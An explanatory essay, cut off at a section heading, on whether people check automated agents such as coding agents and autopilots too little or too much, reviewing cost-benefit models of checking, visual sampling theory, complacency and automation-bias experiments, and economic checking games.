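# Do People Check Automated Agents Too Little or Too Much?

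## How much checking is the right amount?

A programmer who works with a coding agent describes a task, such as fixing a bug in an online shop's payment code, and then supervises the agent as it works. The agent opens files, edits them, runs commands and reports that it has finished. It may take several hundred such actions in an afternoon. The programmer can read each action before it runs, check occasionally, or read only the finished code.

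An automated agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions itself. Coding agents and autopilots are both examples. If a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) chooses the actions, the system is usually called an AI agent. A programmer who uses a coding agent is its overseer, the person responsible for noticing and stopping its errors. Pilots and control-room operators have had this role for decades, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long examined how well they perform it.

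A common worry is that people trust machines too much and check them too little. That may be true, but judging it requires knowing how much checking is right, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Terms

The checking rate is the share of an agent's actions or outputs that the overseer inspects. The detection rate is the share of errors in those inspected items that the overseer catches. A programmer who opens 80 of an agent's 100 changes has a checking rate of 80 percent. If those 80 changes contain ten errors and the programmer spots three, the detection rate is 30 percent. Either rate can be high while the other is low. Many coding tools raise the checking rate with permission prompts, which require the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs, but the user may still miss an error in that action. Many tools also let the user turn the prompts off with an auto-approve setting.

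The right amount of checking is the point at which the benefit of one more check would equal the time and effort it takes. People under-monitor when they check less than this and over-monitor when they check more.

Complacency means monitoring a reliable automated system less than a stated rule or norm requires. If a manual demands a reading every five minutes, an operator who takes one every ten is complacent by that standard. The same operator is also over-monitoring if a reading every fifteen minutes would have been enough. Automation bias concerns what people do with evidence. It means accepting an automated system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence, as when a programmer reads an agent's note that all tests passed and approves the change without running them.

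An error that gets past the overseer does not by itself show that the overseer checked too little. A programmer might inspect every change and still catch only half the errors. If the agent makes ten errors, five get through, and the programmer can't stop them by checking more changes because every change is already checked. Another programmer might never read the agent's edits to code comments, which don't affect how the program runs. Eventually a misleading comment will get through and waste twenty minutes of a colleague's time, but reading every comment for a year to prevent that would have taken far longer.

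Even a sensible overseer fails to detect some signals, but investigators who see the error afterwards may be tempted to infer a fault in the person. Moray and Inagaki, two researchers on the supervision of automation, objected to this habit in 2000. *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling operators "complacent" blames them for the signals they failed to detect.

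### The value of a single check

Suppose an agent is about to perform an action. Let p be the chance that the action contains an error, and L the loss that stopping the error would prevent. Let d be the detection rate, here the chance that an overseer who inspects the action would catch the error, and c the cost of the inspection, which is mostly the value of the overseer's time.

Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the overseer pays c for certain and still suffers the loss whenever there is an error and the inspection fails to find it, which happens with probability p × (1 − d). The expected cost is then c + p × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting this from the cost of not checking leaves p × d × L − c. A check is therefore worth making when

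p × d × L > c.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. One action in 500 contains an error, an error costs 2,000 dollars, and a check costs one dollar, or about a minute of a programmer's time. Each unchecked action then carries an expected loss of four dollars. An overseer with a detection rate of 0.5 removes half of that, so the check is worth two dollars and should go ahead. Now lower the detection rate to 0.136, a figure that comes from a recent experiment on permission prompts. The same check is worth 0.54 dollars, roughly half its price, and the overseer should skip it. Over a thousand actions the sums look like this:

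| | No checks | Every action checked, d = 0.5 | Every action checked, d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected losses from errors | $4,000 | $2,000 | $3,456 |
| Total | $4,000 | $3,000 | $4,456 |

The overseer in the last column would do better to check nothing. By the rule, that person checks too much, even though they miss most of the errors. Anyone who counted only the missed errors would have concluded that the person checks too little.

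This overseer could save more by improving the checks than by giving them up. Giving them up saves 456 dollars per thousand actions, while raising the detection rate to 0.5 at the same cost per check saves 1,456. Even a more expensive check may be worthwhile. One that costs two dollars and catches 80 percent of errors returns 3.20 dollars, a slightly larger net gain than the one-dollar check that catches half. When detection is poor, better checks may well be the remedy, and an instruction to "check more" can make matters worse.

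The example also treats all actions alike, but their expected losses differ. An overseer with a detection rate of 0.136 and a one-dollar check breaks even when the expected loss, p × L, is about 7.35 dollars. Most actions in the example fall below that. A command that deletes customer records, with the same one-in-500 chance of being wrong but 50,000 dollars at stake, has an expected loss of 100 dollars, and even this weak check recovers 13.60 dollars of it. An ideal overseer would rank the actions by p × d × L and work down the list until the next check recovered only what it cost. That stopping point is the "amount" in the definitions of under- and over-monitoring. Someone can make the right number of checks but still check the wrong actions, for instance by choosing those with the most salience, which is how strongly something attracts attention regardless of its importance.

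The inequality omits several factors. Overseers sometimes stop an action that was fine. If a check wrongly blocks one good action in ten, and each block wastes ten dollars, that adds about a dollar to the cost of every check, and the two-dollar check from the example barely breaks even. Overseers can also use the results of checks to revise their estimate of p, lowering it after a run of clean inspections and raising it after a bad one, so early checks on an unfamiliar agent can be worth more than the formula implies. Fatigue makes checks less valuable because a tired overseer catches less. A check can also be worthwhile without finding anything if the party under inspection behaves better because of it.

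### Doing without the work, and running out of time

An overseer can also discard an agent's work unread, instead of checking or trusting it. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models this three-way choice for people reading research papers, at a time when AI makes papers easy to write. Each author has a reputation, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct paper brings a value V, and using an incorrect one does damage D. If verification is perfect, verifying a paper is better than trusting it when the chance that it is wrong, times D, exceeds the cost of verifying. This is the rule above with d set to 1. Verifying is better than ignoring the paper when the chance that it is right, times V, exceeds the same cost. Readers should therefore verify papers by authors with middling reputations, trust those by very reliable authors, and ignore those by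 very unreliable ones.

With the values Kuhle uses for illustration (V = 1, D = 2) and a verification cost of 0.2, readers should verify papers whose chance of being correct is between 20 and 90 percent. In a footnote, Kuhle considers verification that catches only some errors, and concludes only that the range of papers worth verifying still shrinks as attention becomes scarce. But weak detection itself also narrows the range much further. If readers catch half the errors, they should verify only papers with a 60 to 80 percent chance of being correct. Below 60 percent, finding no errors doesn't make a paper reliable enough to justify the effort of checking it.

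The model also defines c more carefully. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, so c is whatever they could have achieved by using the attention a check takes on something else. As the number of papers grows, c rises. In the limit where writing takes no effort, readers verify the same number of papers as before, but the share they verify falls towards zero.

The same arithmetic applies to a programmer who moves from one coding agent to ten without getting a longer working day. The checking rate should probably fall, so a falling rate is poor evidence of growing complacency. An employer could hire more overseers or buy tools that make each check quicker. Kuhle finds that the band widens again if the effort needed to verify falls faster than the effort needed to write.

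### How hard to look, and whose loss counts

An overseer who decides to check must also decide how closely. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a formal model around that choice. A worker either does a task by hand or delegates it to an AI system and then puts some effort s, between 0 and 1, into verifying the result. On finding an error, the worker redoes the task. The chance of finding an error, written φ(s), rises with effort, quickly at first and then more slowly, because the first minutes of checking turn up the obvious faults. Further effort goes into expensive things like recomputing a result independently, so the cost of verifying, C(s), tends to climb faster as effort increases. Huang and colleagues call the net gain the verification surplus:

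(1 − a) × ((b + ℓ) × w − H) × φ(s) − C(s)

In this expression, a is the chance that the AI system gets the task right, and w is the chance that the worker does. The worker gains b from success, loses ℓ from failure, and spends effort H to do the task by hand. In the simpler rule, 1 − a corresponds to p, φ(s) to d, and C(s) to c. The remaining middle term corresponds to L, which is smaller than the full stake because redoing the task takes effort and may also fail.

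Workers differ in how much error detection they get from a unit of effort, which the paper calls verification reliability. Below a certain reliability, even a little checking isn't worth the effort, so a worker who delegates has no reason to check. The paper's formulas and default values put this threshold at about 0.18 for a worker who does the task itself at medium speed. At a reliability of 0.5, the best level of effort is 0.67, and the worker catches 40 percent of the AI system's errors. At a reliability of 2, the best level of effort falls to 0.59, and the worker catches 70 percent. Because a more reliable checker can catch more errors with less effort, time spent checking is an unreliable guide to the quality of oversight.

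Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in behaviour. In the model, the worker's payoff is a straight-line function of the amount of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A slight change in skill can switch the best choice from one to the other. Adding a penalty that grows with the amount of delegation makes this change more gradual. None of this involves bias, since the workers know how good the AI system is and act in their own interest.

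Workers choose the effort that is best for themselves, which can be less than their institution wants. In the paper's default example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30 percent of the burden of the worker's effort. A worker with a reliability of 0.5 does best with an effort of 0.67, but the institution would choose the full effort of 1. Anyone who says that people check too little therefore has to say whose losses they are counting. For a coding agent, the gap between the two amounts could be wide, since the person who approves a change rarely bears the losses from an outage.

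Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate a detection rate from records. They use one clinician's results on 38 cases, taken from data on clinicians who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without seeing an AI system's output. A case counted as correct only if the answer matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right 44.7 percent of the time, the AI system alone 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI system 39.5 percent. If the clinician improved on the AI system only by catching its errors and redoing those cases, the implied detection rate is 0.093. Yet under their model, verification took up about nine-tenths of the time the clinician spent on the assisted cases.

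It looks like a striking case of intensive checking that finds little. But the number is fragile, because in a set of 38 cases, the gap between 36.8 and 39.5 percent is a single X-ray. The method also assumes that the clinician never changed a correct AI reading to a wrong one, and any such mistake would lower the estimate. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way of fitting data to the model and do not claim that it tests the model.

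### How long to wait between looks

Many overseers watch something that keeps changing, such as a pressure gauge or an agent in the middle of a long job, and have to decide when to look again.

Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom Systems*, started from the fact that the eyes can fix on only one place at a time, so that a person with several instruments has to sample them in turn. The theory came from communications engineering. If a signal contains no fluctuations faster than W cycles per second (its bandwidth), one can reconstruct it completely from samples at a rate of 2W per second. A pointer whose fastest swing takes ten seconds needs a look every five. Each look also takes time, and more of it when the pointer ranges widely or the observer must read it precisely:

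time per look = K × log₂(A/E) + C

where A is the typical size of the signal's swings, E the error the observer can tolerate, K the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and C the time spent moving the eyes. Multiplying by 2W gives the fraction of the observer's time that one instrument takes up. Add these fractions across the panel, and if the total exceeds 1 the observer will fall behind, however diligent.

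In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) tested the theory. Five high-school students each watched six dials whose bandwidths ran from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second, and pressed a switch whenever a pointer went beyond a limit. Once the students had practised for about ten hours, a film camera recorded their eyes. A look at a dial takes about 0.4 seconds, so a person can make about 2.5 looks a second. The researchers chose bandwidths that would require nearly that many.

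The students looked more often at the faster dials. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018), which returned to the task with modern eye trackers, describes the classic finding as a linear rise in glance rate with bandwidth. The rise was less steep than the theory predicted because the students looked at the slow dials more often than they needed to. In a later run with less predictable signals, two students looked at the fastest dial 1.16 times a second, close to the theoretical 1.28. They looked at the slowest about 0.18 times a second, when 0.04 would have been enough. Senders and colleagues attributed the extra looks to forgetting. If that is right, the students over-monitored only by the standard of an ideal observer with a perfect memory, because someone who cannot remember a reading for 25 seconds has a reason to look again sooner.

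One of the six dials failed for an entire recording, and the student watching them spent the spare time on the other five, adding a little over one extra look per second in total. According to the theory, those extra looks were unnecessary. But the student had nothing else to do, and by the p × d × L rule, a check that takes up no useful time is worth making even if the chance of an error is tiny.

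Most overseers want to know whether a signal has crossed a limit and don't need to reconstruct the signal itself. Senders and colleagues treat this case separately. The effort of looking and the harm from missing a crossing together determine a threshold probability, and the observer should look again once the chance that the signal is out of bounds reaches it. The right interval therefore depends on the last reading. Elkind worked out the formula for a signal that varies randomly around an average.

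Suppose a process's readings lose most of their predictive value over about ten minutes, the alarm limit is two standard deviations above the average, and the overseer will accept a 1 percent chance that the process will be over the limit at the next look. The overseer can wait 6.7 minutes after an average reading, but only 1.3 minutes after a reading one standard deviation above average. If misses become less harmful and the overseer will accept a 2 percent chance, the wait after an average reading grows to about 15 minutes. Someone who looks every five minutes is therefore looking too often at some times and too seldom at others, and an average over the whole shift would not show these errors.

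Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, added the payoff to the calculation. The supervisor resets the controls at every look, using the best information then available, and the procedure finds the waiting time between looks that gives the highest payoff. It uses preposterior analysis, a Bayesian technique for estimating what information will be worth before anyone has it. The supervisor considers each possible reading, works out what action it would prompt and how much better that would be than continuing without looking, and averages the gains over the possibilities. Looking is worthwhile if the average gain exceeds what the supervisor gives up by looking.

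A much simpler case than Sheridan's shows the trade-off. An agent on a long job makes r errors per hour, each of which costs h dollars per hour until someone finds it. The overseer looks every T hours at a cost of c per look and always spots an error that is there. An error waits half an interval on average, so the total cost per hour is c/T + r × h × T/2, which is lowest at

T = √(2c / (r × h)).

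If a process goes wrong once every 50 hours, an undetected error loses 100 dollars an hour, and each check costs one dollar, the best interval between checks is one hour. Checks should be half as frequent if they cost four times as much, or if errors are a quarter as frequent.

If each check has an independent one-in-two chance of finding the error, the best interval between checks drops from an hour to about 35 minutes. Poor detection makes a one-off check less valuable, but a persistent error can still be found later, so extra checks can make up for weak ones. Checking twice as often for an error that the overseer would miss every time doubles the work without finding it. A silent defect, one that sets off no warning and passes the checks supplied, may well be of that kind.

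People do not choose these intervals on their own. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked people to predict a randomly varying signal, penalised them for each sample and for errors in their predictions, and compared their choices with the best strategy. People were consistently reluctant to choose a long interval, even when it was best. Like the slow dials result, this is an early laboratory finding that people looked more often than the mathematics called for. Both results come from short sessions in which people only had to watch the signal, conditions that strongly favour frequent looking.

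### What a study has to measure

The models differ in detail, but all require roughly the same inputs to determine whether people check too little or too much: how often the system errs, how much harm an error does and to whom, how much of that harm a check can prevent, and how much time and effort the check takes. For a continuous process, the models also require the speed at which things go wrong.

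Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) showed how much depends on these inputs when they reanalyzed data from an earlier study of complacency. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they defined an optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation where automation handled one of several tasks, then measured how much participants lost by departing from it. People who worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring grew more efficient over the sessions, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with the conclusion that complacency explained the poor performance.

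Their model also gave the same optimal strategy regardless of how reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with the p × d × L rule, under which a lower error rate makes each check worth less if nothing else changes. An operator can meet one reasonable standard and fail another, so readers can't tell which one the operator failed if a study doesn't state its standard.

Most studies lack some of the inputs needed to work out the right amount of checking. In the laboratory, researchers usually know the error rate because they insert known faults, called planted errors, so they can measure detection well. But the losses are often just points on a screen, and the only burden of checking is boredom. Planted errors also tend to be far more common than real ones, since an experiment with one error in 500 actions would need an enormous number of actions. Records from real workplaces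 can show how often people approve, interrupt or inspect, but nobody knows how many of the uninspected actions were wrong.

The gaps matter because modest differences can change the verdict. In the worked example, with a detection rate of 0.5, checking breaks even when the agent errs once in 1,000 actions. A researcher who knows only that the agent errs between once in 500 actions and once in 2,000 cannot say whether an overseer who skips the checks is negligent or sensible.

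Some cases can be judged with partial information. If people almost never catch a certain kind of error by reading, then reading for it is almost never worth the time. If they inspect harmless actions but approve dangerous ones without checking, when the dangerous ones would have taken no longer to inspect, they are using their effort badly, whatever the right total amount of checking is.

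## Do operators of conventional automation watch it too little?

Autopilots, alarm systems and process controllers work correctly nearly all the time. Since the early 1990s, researchers have had people supervise simulated versions of such systems, made the automation fail without warning, and counted how many noticed. Many participants missed failures they were quite capable of seeing. It is harder to tell whether they looked too rarely, because someone who divides their attention well can still miss a failure.

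### Missed failures in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants manually kept a drifting marker on a target (tracking) and managed the fuel. Automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

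The researchers varied the automation's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed low or stayed high, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation had changing reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that this kind of complacency affects performance.

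The gap was between steady and changing automation, not between good and bad automation. Some people in the constant-reliability group had automation that was always poor, so under the p × d × L rule they had plenty of reason to look. But the result doesn't show which group looked the right amount. Changing reliability gives a person something new to learn every ten minutes, so each look is worth more and a sensible overseer would look more often. The people with changing automation may also have looked too much.

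When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. So they could recognise the failures, but had trouble detecting them when they also had other tasks to do. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accordingly treats attention as central to both complacency and automation bias.

But the participants may have had good reason to look less often. When they also had to track a target and manage fuel, each look took more away from their other tasks, which raises c and makes fewer looks worthwhile. To show that they cut back too far, one would have to know how many seconds of poor tracking are as bad as one missed malfunction, and a simulation offers no natural way to set that number.

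Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested automation that failed about as rarely as real systems do. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. One test checked whether they would notice a single automation failure in three sessions. Such high reliability severely impaired their monitoring. They also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system and when the displays demanded more thought. As reliability rose, they trusted the automation more and their monitoring got worse.

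*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a doctoral dissertation that Scerbo supervised, reports two closely matching studies in which people who reported more trust in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored less well.

These findings fit the common worry about complacency, but even an ideal overseer would show some of the same pattern. Under the square-root rule, if failures become a hundred times rarer and nothing else changes, the best interval between looks becomes ten times as long. An overseer who follows the rule will then take about ten times as long to notice a failure, and will miss it altogether if its signs disappear before the next look. The effect of complexity suggests that some misses are also a problem of detection rather than of how often people check, since a person can look at a demanding display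 and still not recognise the failure.

Some people may be poor monitors. In the 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a 20-statement questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency. One statement is that using a cash machine instead of a bank teller saves time. In 2001, Prinzel and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 40 students, who then watched an automated system while doing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand, according to *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research corporation MITRE.

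Students who scored above the median were worse at monitoring, as the scale's name suggests, but they were also worse at tracking. If they had neglected the automation because they trusted it, they would have had more attention for tracking and should have done it at least as well as the other students. Scores on the scale also rose closely with scores for everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match), and with proneness to boredom (0.60). The scale may well measure general inattentiveness as much as trust in machines.

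### Why misses are poor evidence

Moray and Inagaki's objection from 2000 applies to all the results that infer how people watched from what they missed. Suppose each fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, and an operator with several other duties does best overall by looking at the gauge every 20 seconds. Faults start at random moments, so the operator misses the half that end before the next look, despite checking as often as they should. A colleague who looks every ten seconds catches every fault but neglects more important work. A researcher who counted misses would rank the colleague first.

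To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher has to compare where and when the operator looked with a normative model, which specifies the readings a good operator would take and when. Moray and Inagaki call sampling that meets this standard "eutactic".

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to set such a standard with their sampling model, and by its measure people inefficiently monitored automation whose reliability was constant and high. This shows that people divided their attention badly, but not whether they looked too seldom, too often, or at the wrong moments.

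Participants may have improved over the sessions because they were still learning to do several unfamiliar tasks at once, and this practice outweighed any growing trust. Bailey and Scerbo found the opposite trend, but they judged participants by the failures they caught, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Counting what operators verify

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a task in which the right readings are easier to specify. The participant supervises the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The readings that would confirm or contradict its diagnosis are hidden until the participant clicks on a gauge, and each disappears after ten seconds, so the software can log every reading the participant checks.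 The participant also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a symbol that appears at random. For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify the diagnosis.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, ran this task with 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, and during these the students opened an average of 60 percent of the relevant readings. The aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth and last fault, and 74 percent of the students ordered the repair it recommended.

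The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who accepted it had opened 49 percent. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of misses, because the researchers stated a standard for checking and measured the students against it before the wrong diagnosis appeared.

Whether operators appear to check too little depends heavily on the standard used, though. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 56 students a revised version of the task and scored them against two lists, one of every reading useful for checking a diagnosis and one of only the strictly necessary readings. Over two hours of work with a reliable aid, the students opened fewer and fewer of the useful readings, which counts as growing complacency by the first list. But they kept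 opening about 93.5 percent of the necessary ones, with no significant decline. Manzey and colleagues describe the change as optimisation, since the students learned which readings they could do without.

Students completed somewhat fewer of the necessary steps when these took more effort. They completed 97.6 percent when two readings were enough, and 91.1 percent when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. Three groups of 14 each used a different version of the aid. One version only named the fault, another also listed the repair steps, and the third carried out the repair steps as soon as the student confirmed them. Students with the third version left out more of the necessary steps on the hardest faults, and they took about 21 seconds to settle on the right repair, compared with 28 for the others.

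After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, though 13 of the 14 students who worked without one identified the same fault correctly. Only seven of those 18 students had cut their checks short. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, and accepted its diagnosis anyway. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it didn't.

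The students who had the aid made fewer mistakes overall than those who worked by hand. They diagnosed about 100 percent of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91 percent by hand. Over all 19 faults, students averaged roughly 0.4 wrong diagnoses with the aid and 1.7 by hand. Those who relied on the aid made a mistake that they probably wouldn't have made alone, but they avoided several others. A study that reports only what happens when automation fails leaves out the mistakes that automation prevents.

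### What failures in training change

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half of the students practised before the test with an aid that sometimes failed. Its alarm stayed silent for two of ten faults, and the experimenter told the students how well they had detected these faults. The other half practised with an aid that worked perfectly, so they knew only from the warning that it might fail.

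Students who had experienced the silent alarm in training checked the system more often when nothing seemed to be wrong. In the two minutes before a fault, they opened 19 readings a minute, while students who had only been warned about it opened 14. The first time the alarm failed in the test, 80 percent of the warned group overlooked the fault until it had become severe, compared with 18 percent of the experienced group. At the second silent alarm, the figures were 22 percent and 18 percent. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training. The groups were tiny, however, and 18 percent is two people out of eleven.

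The researchers had no model of how often people should check during these quiet periods, so nobody can say whether 14 readings a minute was too few. People were checking often, about once every four seconds, but most of those who looked that often missed the fault. They may have been opening the wrong readings, or opening the right ones without taking them in.

The training had no effect on how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened the same share of relevant readings and accepted the wrong diagnosis at nearly the same rate. By then the alarm had failed twice in the previous four faults. Many of the students had therefore just seen the aid fail, but they went on trusting its diagnoses.

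Bahner and colleagues recount that Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse pattern in 2006. Their students, after encountering false diagnoses in training, verified diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more often when the aid reported no fault. People appear to keep a separate estimate of p for each thing a machine does. That is reasonable if the parts fail independently, but less so if one fault, such as a bad sensor, can both disable the alarm and corrupt the diagnosis.

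*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) compared the effects of bad and good experiences with a diagnostic aid. The study divided 88 students, all of whom had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, into four groups. For two of the groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave each group either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one.

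The researchers had expected that a longer run of correct diagnoses would make people more likely to accept a wrong one, but it had no significant effect. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and three of 22 after 20. (Other experiments do find that checking fades with success.) Reichenbach and colleagues reported how many readings students opened only for the two groups that worked longest, and the difference between these was modest:

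| Experiment | Readings opened while the aid was right | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 60% of relevant readings | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, all three aids | 93.5% of necessary readings | 43% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, 20 correct diagnoses, no earlier failure | 92.0% of necessary readings | 14% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues, 20 correct diagnoses, one earlier failure | 97.4% of necessary readings | 9% |

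Among students who had seen no earlier failure, Manzey's and Reichenbach's opened almost the same share of the necessary readings but accepted the wrong diagnosis at very different rates. The experiments differed in training and other ways, so we can't tell from the table what caused the difference. The table does suggest that how much people check is a poor guide to what they will catch, at least once they are opening nearly everything they need.

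The 2010 review says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is right if "prevent" means eliminate, since every student in these experiments had been warned to check, and some in every experiment still accepted a wrong diagnosis. But experiencing the right kind of failure reduced the number who did so, which matters for designing training.

### Pilots at work

Most of these participants were students with a few hours' practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts show complacency and automation bias too, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Gawron describes two experiments by Riley that suggest people vary in how they use automation. In one, students could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. Although the system might have helped them, overall use was low, at 35 percent in normal conditions and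 50 percent under a heavy workload. In a similar experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing.

Most evidence from real flights comes from reports of things that went wrong. Jones and Endsley (1996) classified errors in situation awareness, which means knowing what one's aircraft and its surroundings are doing, in 143 incidents reported to the American Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992. In their results, as reproduced by Gawron, failure to monitor was the major problem, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category.

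This agrees with the flight simulator results, where people missed failures when they had several things to do. But incident reports cannot show that pilots monitor too little in general. Crews don't file reports when they look away from an instrument and nothing happens, so we can't use the reports to calculate how often a given amount of monitoring leads to trouble. Hindsight may also lead people to classify a case as "failure to monitor" when the pilot was rightly dealing with something that seemed more urgent.

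### Whether the checks were worth making

The Berlin students were complacent by the researchers' standard, because they were told to verify every diagnosis and didn't always do so. Whether they also checked too little depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis was for them.

The experiment by Manzey and colleagues allows a rough estimate of whether checking was worth the time. The aid was wrong once in 19 faults. A student who accepted the wrong diagnosis lost 60 seconds to the useless repair and then had to diagnose the fault again, which might have taken another 30. Averaged over 19 faults, the expected loss is less than five seconds per fault. Opening and reading two to four gauges would probably take longer. If time was all that mattered, even a perfect check wasn't worth making, and the students who opened nearly every necessary reading were over-monitoring. They also received 70 euros for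 completing the study, with no penalty for a wrong repair.

However, the task was to keep a spacecraft's crew alive. Anyone who took that story seriously would value a correct repair very highly and check everything, so the instruction to verify every diagnosis makes sense on that view. Students could reasonably have acted on either view. The flight simulations are ambiguous in the same way, because no one stated how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with poor tracking.

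The stakes are clearer in real cockpits. Gawron's example of distraction is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami, when the crew were busy with a landing-gear light and didn't notice that the aircraft was losing height. Suppose the attention lost to a glance at the altimeter is worth one dollar and a crash costs a billion. The glance is worth making if it has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the crash. A crew that doesn't check the altimeter for minutes while flying low at night is monitoring too little by almost any standard, even if the flight lands safely.

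That verdict rests on enormous losses and a check that takes very little effort. Where a failure does less harm, the experiments support only the narrower claim that people who have several tasks and steady automation miss failures they would catch if monitoring were their only job, and that they miss more when failures are rare. Some of those misses are acceptable because people get other work done. More checking of the same kind would not have helped the 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

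## What do experiments on checking and inspection show?

Economists and psychologists study checking more simply, with games played for money. They set the price of each check and the loss it prevents, so they can work out whether players check too little or too much. In the cockpit and spacecraft simulations, the right amount of checking was uncertain because nobody had set how much a missed fault mattered. The games leave out most of what makes oversight hard, but they show that checking too little and checking too much can have the same cause.

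### Checks that seldom pay and checks that usually do

Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click Or Skip*, studied checks that take a single click. Forty-eight people, mostly students, played each of three games for 100 rounds. In every round the player pressed either "Check" or "Continue" and then saw what both buttons would have paid. Nobody told the players the odds or the price of a check, so they had to learn from the results. Both choices took the same number of clicks, so checking was no slower or more tedious than continuing.

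The rental game models a customer's choice of whether to glance at a car-rental contract before accepting it. In one contract in ten, hidden charges cost the customer 11 points. A check costs one point and prevents that loss. By the p × d × L rule, a check saves 0.1 × 1 × 11 = 1.1 points on average, slightly more than it costs, so a player who wants the most money should always check. But in nine rounds out of ten, the check finds nothing and leaves the player a point worse off. In the first round, 71 percent of players checked. By the third round only 23 percent did, and the average over all 100 rounds was 41 percent.

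The other two games reverse the odds, so that checking usually gains a point but one time in ten loses ten. In one, a driver reads an incoming text message, which satisfies curiosity but occasionally leads to an accident or a fine. In the other, a traveller keeps searching after a good hotel offer and usually does slightly better, but occasionally misses an outstanding offer. Checking loses points on average in both games, yet players did it about 64 percent of the time.

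| Game | Average payoff from continuing | Average payoff from checking | Rounds in which checking pays more | Average checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental contract | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10% | 41% |
| Text message | 0 | −0.1 | 90% | 64% |
| Hotel offer | 2.0 | 1.9 | 90% | 64% |

Roth and colleagues explain all three results with a model in which people rely on small samples of their own experience. Before each choice, the player recalls a few earlier rounds at random, compares what the two buttons paid on average in those rounds, and presses the one with the higher average. The number of rounds recalled varies between one and nine. The researchers took that upper limit from earlier research on other choices and did not tune it to these games.

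Small samples usually leave out rare events. If hidden charges turn up in a tenth of rounds, someone who recalls five rounds has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of recalling any charges. Checking looks better if they recall even one round with charges, and otherwise looks like a waste of a point. The model predicts a checking rate of 34 percent in the rental game and 64 percent in the other two, close to what players did. It does not explain why more than 70 percent checked in the opening round of every game. Presumably they did so because a button marked "Check" sounds like the prudent choice. The sample size that best fitted each player in the rental game ranged from one round to at least 55.

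The mistakes were tiny, however. Points were worth about half a US cent each, so the average player in the rental game gave up about three cents over the session by not always checking. Luck could easily hide a difference that small. About 45 percent of players should see hidden charges in nine or fewer of their 100 rounds. For those players, checking lost money over their session, and someone with a perfect memory would have had good reason to stop. The three games are therefore weak evidence that people skip checks that are clearly worth making, but better evidence that people respond more to how often a check pays off than to how much it pays on average. The average payoffs differed by only 0.1 points in every game, yet the checking rates moved in opposite directions.

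### When checking clearly pays

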